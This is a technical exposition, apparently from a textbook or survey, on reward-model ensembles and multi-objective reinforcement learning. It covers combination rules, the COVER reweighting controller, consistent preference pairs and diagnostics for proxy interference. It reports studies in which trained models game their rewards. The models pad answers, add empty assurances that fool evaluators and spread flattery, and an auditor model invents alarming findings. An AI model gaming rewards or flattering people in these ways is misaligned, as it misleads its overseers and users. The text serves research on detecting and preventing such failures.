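Disagreement between members does not reveal an error c that they all share, because c cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the members' scores can reveal it either. For example, if every member gives an extra point to answers that contain a list, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really made answers one point better. Only outside information, such as human ratings or a reference answer, can distinguish the two cases.

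Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* considers members drawn at random from the same training process. As the number of members K grows, the true reward earned by the trained policy approaches what it would earn from training on the members' expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. That expected score includes any bias the members share.

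The same limit applies to *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the average score's error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For a single member choosing among 32 responses, this bound is 2.6σ. Five members with ρ = 0.6 reach the same bound at about 160 responses, and an unlimited number of members reach it at about 320.

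### Three ways to combine the scores

Some developers replace the average with a more cautious rule. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules:

- **Mean:** r̄ = (1/K) Σ_j r_j
- **Worst member:** min_j r_j
- **Mean minus a penalty:** r̄ − λ · (1/K) Σ_j (r_j − r̄)²

The penalty is the variance of the members' scores for one response, multiplied by a coefficient λ. The table applies the rules to invented scores from three members, with λ = 0.5.

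| Response | True quality | Scores from members 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Worst member | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 6 | 6, 5, 7 | 6.00 | 5 | 5.67 |
| B: exploits member 1 | 3 | 10, 5, 4 | 6.33 | 4 | 2.89 |
| C: exploits all three | 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 8 | 8.00 |
| D: excellent but unusual | 8 | 3, 9, 9 | 7.00 | 3 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because member 1 overrates B by seven points. Both cautious rules correct this mistake, but they also rank D, the best response, below A because member 1 underrates D. All three rules put C first.

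Suppose the policy starts by writing the four responses equally often, so that average quality is 4.75 and the average variance between members is 3.89. After idealized training on the mean with a total pressure of 1, C makes up 59% of responses. Average quality has fallen to 3.74 and the variance to 2.56, so the members agree more as the responses get worse. The cautious rules do more harm here. C reaches 93% under the worst-member rule and 90% with the penalty, because both lower the scores of its competitors. If the policy could write only A and B, the cautious rules would raise quality, while training on the mean would lower it.

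The worst-member rule also makes the reward for each response depend only on the member that scores it lowest. For A, one more point from member 2 adds a point to the reward, while one more point from member 1 or 3 adds nothing. For B only member 3 counts, and for D only member 1. The member that determines the reward can change during training. If the policy learns to write a version of A that member 2 scores at 7 instead of 5, the reward rises by only one point, because member 1's score of 6 is now the lowest and further increases in member 2's score have no effect.

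This asymmetry can become permanent if the members use different scales. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which sets the probability that people prefer y to y′ at 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Because only the difference between the scores matters, each member's zero point is arbitrary. If member 3 scored every response in the table ten points lower, its score would always be the lowest, and the other two would have no influence on the minimum. The mean would still rank the responses in the same order. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

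The disagreement penalty can give a member negative influence. A small increase in member j's score changes the reward by (1/K)[1 − 2λ(r_j − r̄)] times that increase. For B, this factor is −0.89 for member 1, +0.78 for member 2 and +1.11 for member 3, so a higher score from member 1 lowers the reward. The three factors add up to one, so raising all three scores by a point still raises the reward by a point. The same is true of the mean and the worst-member rule, so none of the rules discounts an error that every member makes equally.

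### Members from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data. These models differed only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the training examples. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

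In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 and members of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single member, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores reduced it, but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first four members.

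Disagreement between members was a useful warning in these experiments. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the members' mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. Noisy labels also made the members disagree much more from the start, so the ensemble had more errors specific to individual members to remove. However, the members had the same pretraining, and the large model that labeled their training data also judged the results. The experiments therefore could not reveal any bias that real human ratings might have passed on to every member.

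### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members would make more varied errors if they were pretrained separately. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, two of which used human preference data. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

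The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples from the training distribution. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of the same 16 responses more than half the time. Similar test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how reward models will behave once a policy searches for high scores.

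The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles of five that shared the same pretraining but were fine-tuned separately. They used best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy.

| Reward from 3-billion-parameter models | Win rate |
|---|---|
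| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members, separate fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five members, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and cautious rules were slightly better only with smaller models on the Reddit task. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

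The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that was not trained on that data, they found more over-optimization.

Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately rewarded five habits. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. Training for factual accuracy produced short news summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

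Overall, the members' rankings became less similar during reinforcement learning, even though the members agreed in rewarding these habits. A developer watching average disagreement could therefore see it rise and still miss the shared exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions on familiar examples but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every member makes the same extrapolation error.

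### More varied judges

If separate pretraining helps, ensemble members from different developers might help more. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They prompted an evaluator model to judge whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model that evaluated its own answers improved from about 30% accuracy to more than 90%. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and its solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

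Averaging the rewards from four evaluators (the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy still found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted, even though averaging logarithms is fairly cautious. If three evaluators give a "Yes" probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given about 31%.

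Rentschler and Roberts got better results when they showed a single evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%. They did not try this with the four-evaluator ensemble, so it remains unclear whether the ensemble would have added any benefit.

Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules in a smaller test without training. A weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and five reward models scored every answer. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. The mean selected a correct answer 12 times, while the worst-member and penalty rules each did so 13 times. This one-problem difference is far too small to favor either cautious rule. Across all possible panels, using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8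 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

### Cheaper ensembles and repeated rounds

Running several reward models during training takes a lot of compute. The overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that need less. In one, the members share a network and have separate linear scoring layers. In the other, each member has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a fixed network. In one comparison the overview cites, the adapters were more effective against reward hacking. This may be because averaging the linear layers only produces another linear layer on the same network. If each member's score is w_j · f(x, y), where f is the shared network's output, the mean score is w̄ · f(x, y), where w̄ is the average of the w_j, so any error in f carries over to the mean.

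A *weight-averaged reward model* is a single model whose parameters are the average of all the members' parameters, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with one member. Averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the scores when the members are linear scoring layers on a shared network, but usually not when they are whole networks.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both kinds of averaging over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and the gold score.

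In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed over later rounds, though most methods improved little after the third round and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. New labels help because they cover the responses the policy currently writes, including its latest exploits, and so add information that the members' scores lack.

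Training one reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores of every round's model did not clearly improve on using only the newest model, and averaging their parameters gave similar results. This is probably because the older models were not trained on the newer policies' responses, so including those models reintroduced errors that the newest one avoided. With the larger reward models, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to the single model trained on all rounds by the fourth round.

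Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the original policy in every round was most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, training often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even though the reward model had improved.

### When joint training helps

In all these ensembles, the members predict the same overall score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead trained one network to predict several related scores. One output learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The others predict ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimizes

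−E[log σ(w_S · (f_c − f_r))] + E[‖W_M f − ratings‖²]

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), f is the shared network's output, and f_c and f_r are its outputs for the preferred and rejected responses. The first term trains the preference score through w_S, and the second trains the attribute scores through W_M. Both adjust the shared network.

Each set of scores improved the other. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must choose the better of two responses. The researchers trained on 40,000 preference pairs and a separate set of about 20,000 rated responses.

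| Score and model size | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score, 2 billion parameters | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Attribute scores, 2 billion parameters | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Attribute scores, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 79.9% |

An ordinary ensemble of three preference models with 2 billion parameters reached 65.2%. The joint models learned from both datasets, so the table mixes the effect of sharing a network with the effect of having more labels.

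Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison in an experiment on reward hacking. They trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. In best-of-n sampling on prompts from a different source than the training data, this pair did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. The joint model did better than either the pair or the preference model alone. In reinforcement learning on prompts from the same source as the training data, a policy's gold score rose and then fell when it was trained with an ordinary preference model, but kept rising when it was trained with the joint model.

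Using the joint model's preference score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a response's average attribute score is at least c times its preference score, minus a constant ε. But their assumptions bound both scores, so some ε always satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. A simpler explanation, based on the variance formula, is that scores from one network probably share most of their errors, so averaging them removes little error. Joint training would then help by making each score more accurate, which lowers σ², rather than by making the errors less correlated.

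Joint training does not always help. When Tanwar and Atanasova mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, their reward models became less accurate on harmlessness. Their models used a single score for both goals, but the goals sometimes favor opposite responses to the same request. Zhang and colleagues gave each attribute its own output, and their theory assumes that the attribute ratings generally agree with the preference score.

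Their evidence of reduced exploitation also depends on the gold model. The gold model used for the familiar prompts was trained on the full dataset that supplied the reward models' preference pairs. Like the first judge in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, it may have missed exploits that worked on both it and the reward models.

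## Detecting interactions in a training run and correcting them

When a joint training run goes wrong, the developer first has to find out which proxies are affecting which. The checks that need the fewest resources use scores that training already produces. Others require extra training runs or outside judgments of quality.

### Separate logs

A developer who records only the scalarized score can miss a declining proxy, so the first step is to record the average of every proxy on a fixed set of test prompts. This takes little extra work because the scoring code already exists. Lu and Jiang tested their models every five steps. Frequent testing matters because a proxy can collapse quickly. Coverage on XSum, for example, lost almost half its value in ten steps.

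Some proxies also need a log of the raw quantity being scored. In the XSum run, the conciseness score fell from 1.0 to 0.944 even as the summaries shrank to a few tokens, because the standard for conciseness got stricter during training. A log of token counts would have shown the collapse immediately. Logging how often a proxy gives every response to a prompt the same score is also useful, since the proxy contributes nothing to the update on those prompts.

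These logs show which scores moved but not why. Two proxies that move in opposite directions may both be responding to a third.

### Covariance within prompts

The covariance rule can suggest a cause. Suppose the policy writes K responses to a prompt. The estimated covariance between proxies m and j on that prompt is

Ĉ_mj = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_i (r_m,i − r̄_m)(r_j,i − r̄_j)

The developer averages this matrix over prompts and multiplies each entry in column j by the weight on proxy j. Row m then gives how much of proxy m's expected movement comes from its own reward and how much from each of the others. The calculation needs no extra responses, but a single prompt gives a very noisy estimate.

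For two unrelated scores, the standard error of a correlation estimated from K responses is about 1/√(K − 1). With 16 responses, this is 0.26, so about a third of prompts would show a correlation stronger than 0.26 in either direction by chance. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.026, and over 1,000 to 0.008. A developer would need about 107 prompts with 16 responses each to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors, and more if the correlation varies from prompt to prompt.

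Correlations are also undefined on prompts where a score never varies, so it is better to average the covariances and variances across prompts first and compute one correlation from the averages.

Noise makes the share of prompts with a negative covariance hard to interpret. If the true covariance were zero on every prompt, about half the estimates would be negative. In Lu and Jiang's safety run, harmlessness had a negative covariance on 44% of prompts, yet its average covariance was about zero and its score never changed. The 42% they found for helpfulness on IFEval may likewise reflect covariances that were usually close to zero, rather than conflict on 42% of prompts.

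Even a precise estimate covers only the next idealized step. It misses effects that pass between prompts through shared parameters, and in the MBPP and XSum runs the estimate had the wrong sign on average.

### Training with and without each proxy

Separate training runs can test causes more directly. A *single-proxy run* rewards only one proxy, and a *leave-one-out run* removes one proxy from the full bundle. A complete set for three proxies has one joint run, three single-proxy runs and three leave-one-out runs, for a total of 21 runs if each is done with three random seeds.

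Single-proxy runs help separate interference from ordinary instability, as in the earlier comparison between accuracy-only and joint training. But they can also push a proxy much further than joint training would. The conciseness-only policy ended up writing two tokens per response, which is weak evidence of what a conciseness reward does when correctness is also rewarded.

A leave-one-out run removes one proxy and keeps the rest of the bundle in place. In the earlier cluster example, proxy D has a correlation of −0.4 with each of three other proxies, and its covariance with the total is −0.2. Removing any one of the three raises that covariance to +0.2, so D starts to improve. The developer might conclude from one such run that the removed proxy alone caused the problem, but removing either of the others would have had the same effect. Leave-one-out runs can also understate a proxy's effect.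 If two proxies reward the same harmful habit strongly enough, removing one may change very little because the other still rewards it.

Random variation between runs can be large. When Lu and Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with equal weights, accuracy at step 210 averaged 0.31 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and a standard error of about 0.10. If a modified bundle varied as much over three seeds, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to reliably detect an improvement of 0.10.

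Using a smaller model saves compute but may give the wrong answer. Interference in these experiments depended heavily on the model family, and a setting that worked at 1.5 billion parameters was unreliable at 7 billion.

### A table of responses

An experiment that takes less compute starts from a saved copy of the policy partway through training. The developer continues training for a few steps with the current proxy weights, then returns to the saved copy and repeats those steps with one proxy's weight slightly higher. The difference between the two results fills one row of a *response table*. Each additional proxy requires one more short run from the saved copy.

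The table below shows what this procedure would give for the earlier three-proxy example. Each branch consists of ten idealized steps with η = 0.1, and each row raises one weight from 1 to 1.2. The last three columns are for an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, as GRPO does.

| Weight raised | A, plain sum | B, plain sum | C, plain sum | A, normalized | B, normalized | C, normalized |
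|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.80 | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| C | −0.12 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

With a plain sum, the table is the covariance matrix multiplied by 0.2. More weight on A helps B and hurts C. With normalization, more weight on A hurts B as well, even though A and B are positively correlated. The extra weight raises B's covariance with the total by 10% but raises the total's standard deviation by 13%, so B gains less from each step. A response table therefore applies only to the algorithm that produced it.

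For small enough changes, the effect of A's weight on B should equal the effect of B's weight on A under either algorithm. A clear difference in the table suggests that noise is large, the branches ran too long, or an optimizer such as AdamW has changed the direction of the updates. The covariances change during training, so a developer also needs to repeat the procedure at later checkpoints.

Lu and Jiang ran a coarser version on IFEval by training complete models with different fixed weights. The table gives each result relative to equal weights.

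| Weights on helpfulness, instruction following, conciseness | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | +0.28 | −0.08 | +0.05 |

The first row shows little beyond noise, since the equal-weight scores had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 across runs. The larger changes clearly raise helpfulness and lower instruction following to some extent. But each row changes all three weights, so the table cannot show which change caused the drop.

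In the last row, the conciseness score rose even though its weight fell by about 40%. The helpfulness score, a word count capped at 150, was almost perfect, so nearly every response had at least 150 words. These responses still counted as concise under the rule because they were shorter than the run's running average. Both scores therefore improved, although a reader would not necessarily have found the responses concise.

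### Measures outside the bundle

All these checks use the proxies' own scores, so only a held-out measure can show whether the goal has improved. Testing on new prompts is not enough if the same proxies score the answers. For example, a policy that pads its answers to 150 words will do well on Lu and Jiang's helpfulness score on any set of prompts.

Good held-out measures are expensive. With 400 human comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is large enough to hide many small declines. Held-out measures also lose their independence if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose weights, so it helps to reserve one for evaluating the final model.

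A developer may also want to know why an unrewarded behavior is spreading. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified the framework empirically across different training pipelines and models. They aim to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread, and to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

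The covariance rule allows a simple calculation with the same aim. For a yes/no trait that appears in a share p of responses, its covariance with reward j is

p(1 − p) × (average r_j with the trait − average r_j without it)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt contain flattery. With flattery, the average user rating is 0.8 and the average correctness score is 0.55. Without it, the averages are 0.5 and 0.60. Flattery then has a covariance of +0.027 with the rating reward and −0.0045 with the correctness reward. If both weights are 1, training makes flattery more common, and only the rating reward contributes to the increase. To make flattery less common, the developer would have to reduce the weight on ratings to below one-sixth or find a rating that flattery does not improve.

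### COVER: raising a weight automatically

Lu and Jiang turned the covariance rule into an automatic controller called COVER, short for "covariance-floor enforced reweighting". The developer sets a target covariance c*_m for each objective. At every training step, COVER does the following:

1. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the objective's reward and the clipped weight from the extended covariance rule, averaged over each response's tokens. Averaging over the prompts in the batch gives c_m.
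2. It updates a moving average, c̄_m ← (1 − τ)c̄_m + τc_m, because one batch is noisy.
3. It computes the shortfall δ_m = max(0, c*_m − c̄_m).
4. It multiplies the objective's reward weight by exp(η_λ δ_m), where η_λ controls how fast weights can change.

For example, suppose an objective has a weight of 0.33, a target of 0.20 and a moving average of 0.11. If η_λ is 0.1, the shortfall of 0.09 raises the weight by 0.9% per step. After 100 steps with the same shortfall, the weight reaches 0.81. If the other two weights have stayed at 0.33, this objective has 55% of the total weight.

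The shortfall is never negative, so a weight can rise but not fall. While every objective meets its target, COVER is the same as training on a weighted sum with fixed weights. With a positive target, the controller can raise a weight before the covariance becomes negative. It needs no separate gradient for each objective, so it adds very little computation.

With τ = 0.1 and independent noise in each batch, the moving average has less than a quarter of the noise of a single batch, but it takes roughly ten steps to respond to a change.

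On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
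| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy by 0.077 and reduced the drop from the peak by about a third. It also lowered the conciseness score by 0.10 and made responses 63% longer. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects a declining objective but sacrifices conciseness, and that it does not improve the whole trade-off.

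The benefit may have little to do with the covariance measurements. The moving average for accuracy usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached a target of 0.20 or more, so at those targets COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. A target of 0.40 is especially hard to reach. When advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, their covariance with a yes/no reward cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if half the responses are correct and the advantage depends only on that reward. At targets within the usual range, where the measurements did determine when the weight rose, the drop was no smaller than with equal weights. Comparing COVER with a run that raises accuracy's weight on a fixed schedule would test whether the measurements help.

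Some evidence suggests that the timing of weight changes matters. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a run whose weights were fixed at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on instruction following (0.714 vs. 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 vs. 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 vs. 0.764).

Results on other tasks depended on how quickly an objective declined:

- On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell gradually. COVER raised that objective's weight from 50% to 63% of the total and reduced the fall from 0.141 to 0.090. Conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864.
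- On XSum, COVER did not prevent the collapse of coverage, which ended at 0.053 compared with 0.054 under equal weights. Its share of the weight was only 35% after ten steps and 40% at step 100, when the two sharp declines occurred. By the time it reached 68%, the summaries were only a few tokens long. Faithfulness also ended lower, at 0.737 instead of 0.794.
- On GSM8K, accuracy rose and leveled off. COVER reacted as if it were in trouble and raised its weight on 77% of steps, because covariance also shrinks when a score approaches its ceiling. This did little damage, with final accuracy at 0.830 compared with 0.848.

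On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best setting from the smaller model was unreliable. Equal weights gave a final accuracy of 0.299, with a standard deviation of 0.212 across runs, while a target of 0.10 gave 0.449, with a standard deviation of 0.049. With a target of 0.40, accuracy averaged 0.160 at step 210 but later recovered to 0.401. A developer would therefore need several trial runs to choose a target, much as they would to choose a fixed weight.

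### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu, Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed *dynamic reward weighting*, which also changes the weights during training. The version that Lu and Jiang tested uses each objective's gradient instead of covariances. It can therefore capture effects that pass between prompts through shared parameters, but it requires more computation.

This weight-adjustment method made almost no difference in Lu and Jiang's experiments. Its IFEval scores nearly matched those from equal weights. Its final accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal weights and 0.353 for COVER in the same set of runs. Adjusting weights during training is therefore not enough by itself, and these methods need comparison with well-chosen fixed weights.

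### Selecting the training data

When a model learns from fixed pairs of responses, a developer can change the pairs instead of the weights. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair *reward-consistent* if the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a common dataset for helpfulness, the preferred response did not score higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. Training on pairs like these can teach the model to be more helpful but less safe.

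The idea was tested on a model that had already learned to be harmless and was then trained for helpfulness on different parts of a dataset.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain from the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the discarded pairs contained useful information about helpfulness. Filtering also leaves less data to train on.

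The proposed solution is to generate new pairs of responses. For each prompt, the model writes several more responses, and reward models score these and the original two on every objective. The method keeps only pairs in which one response scores higher than the other on every objective. From these, it chooses the pair with the largest gap on the objective that the developer currently wants to improve.

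Suppose three responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2), (7, 8) and (4, 5). The only consistent pair is the second and third, because the second scores higher on both objectives. The model learns to avoid a response that is worse on both, but not how much harmlessness to give up for the first response's extra helpfulness. If more helpful responses to a prompt are always less harmless, there are no consistent pairs. The criterion also becomes stricter as objectives are added. Five unrelated scores would agree on the order of two random responses only one time in 16.

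Xu and colleagues prove that the gradients for two objectives do not oppose each other on a pair if and only if the pair is reward-consistent, meaning that both objectives rank its two responses in the same order. If the rankings differ, the two updates push the model toward different responses. The result does not rule out conflict between different pairs, because an update on one prompt can change the answers to another.

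Generated pairs improved the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate by an average of 13.37% over the original data. A later version of the work, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), reports an average gain of 23.07% when training on both objectives at once and adds a way to relax the criterion. The method is limited by the accuracy of the reward models that label the pairs, so an error they share can still make a bad pair look consistent.

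### Choosing a remedy

The same decline can have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The table matches the check results to remedies, based on the experiments described here and earlier.

| What the checks show | Remedy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy dominates because its scores vary more | Rescale the scores | MO-GRPO prevented the collapse of Japanese translation | GDPO reduced math accuracy to 13.4% in one comparison, where a weighted sum reached 39.0% |
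| The policy earns an easy reward without doing the hard task | Make the easy reward conditional on success at the hard one | Average math accuracy under a length limit rose by about 2 points with GDPO | The rewards become more correlated, so success counts several times |
| A proxy has passed a known limit or fallen below a minimum | Constrain it | Constrained GRPO reached 88.7% on grade-school math, compared with 76.8% for GDPO | The goal can get worse while the proxy stays at its limit |
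| A useful proxy declines slowly and has a low covariance with the total | Raise its weight | COVER raised MATH-500 accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 | Conciseness fell, and XSum coverage still collapsed |
| Preference pairs improve one goal at the expense of another | Select or generate consistent pairs | Harmless responses stayed at 91.0% instead of falling to 56.5% | Filtering alone lost most of the gain in helpfulness |
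| The proxy rises while a held-out measure falls | Replace the proxy | Comparing pairs of investigations made a reward harder to exploit | The new reward still needed extra training cases to prevent false alarms |

The last row refers to an experiment in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), which trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. One reward scored how concerning the findings were, and another gave a yes/no score on targets in which the researchers had planted a hidden behavior. The policy exploited both rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

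Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was more robust, perhaps because a trick that appears in both investigations gives neither an advantage. To keep false alarms low, they also had to include targets with no planted behavior. When these targets made up half of each batch, the quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a stronger untrained model. The score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The realism of the investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the researchers did not optimize it separately.

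Before changing any weight, a developer should check how much the proxy's score varies among responses to the same prompt. A low covariance can mean that other proxies conflict with it or that nearly every response gets the same score. Raising the weight helps only in the first case. In the second, the developer needs prompts or a scoring rule that separates good responses from bad ones. Methods that modify conflicting gradients are another option, but the developer should check the separate logs first, because joint training can lower accuracy even when there is little measured gradient conflict.

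### A goal that no proxy measures

Reweighting the proxies cannot add information that the bundle lacks. Suppose two responses to a prompt get the same score on every proxy, but only one serves the goal. Their scalarized scores are equal under any weights, so the idealized update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. The same holds for multiplying the scores, taking the lowest one, or any other rule that uses only the scores. In a real network, shared parameters may shift the ratio, but the reward still doesn't favor the better response.

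Lu and Jiang's safety experiment is close to this case. The toxicity classifier used for the harmlessness reward does not measure whether a response helps with a dangerous request, so polite instructions for causing harm can score as high as a refusal.

The dangerous answer may even score higher on the other rewards. The helpfulness proxy in this experiment was the word count divided by 120, capped at 1. A 20-word refusal scores 0.17, and a polite 120-word answer to the same dangerous request scores 1. If both are shorter than the running average, they get the same conciseness score. The total is then higher for the dangerous answer at any positive weight on helpfulness, and the extra weight COVER put on harmlessness cannot change that.

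The logs would show no problem, with harmlessness steady at 0.999 and helpfulness rising. The covariance estimates would show that the harmlessness score barely varies, and raising its weight would leave the response table almost unchanged. To discover the failure, someone would have to read the responses or score them with a measure of whether they assist with harm. To correct it, the developer would have to add such a measure to the bundle and keep a different one for testing.
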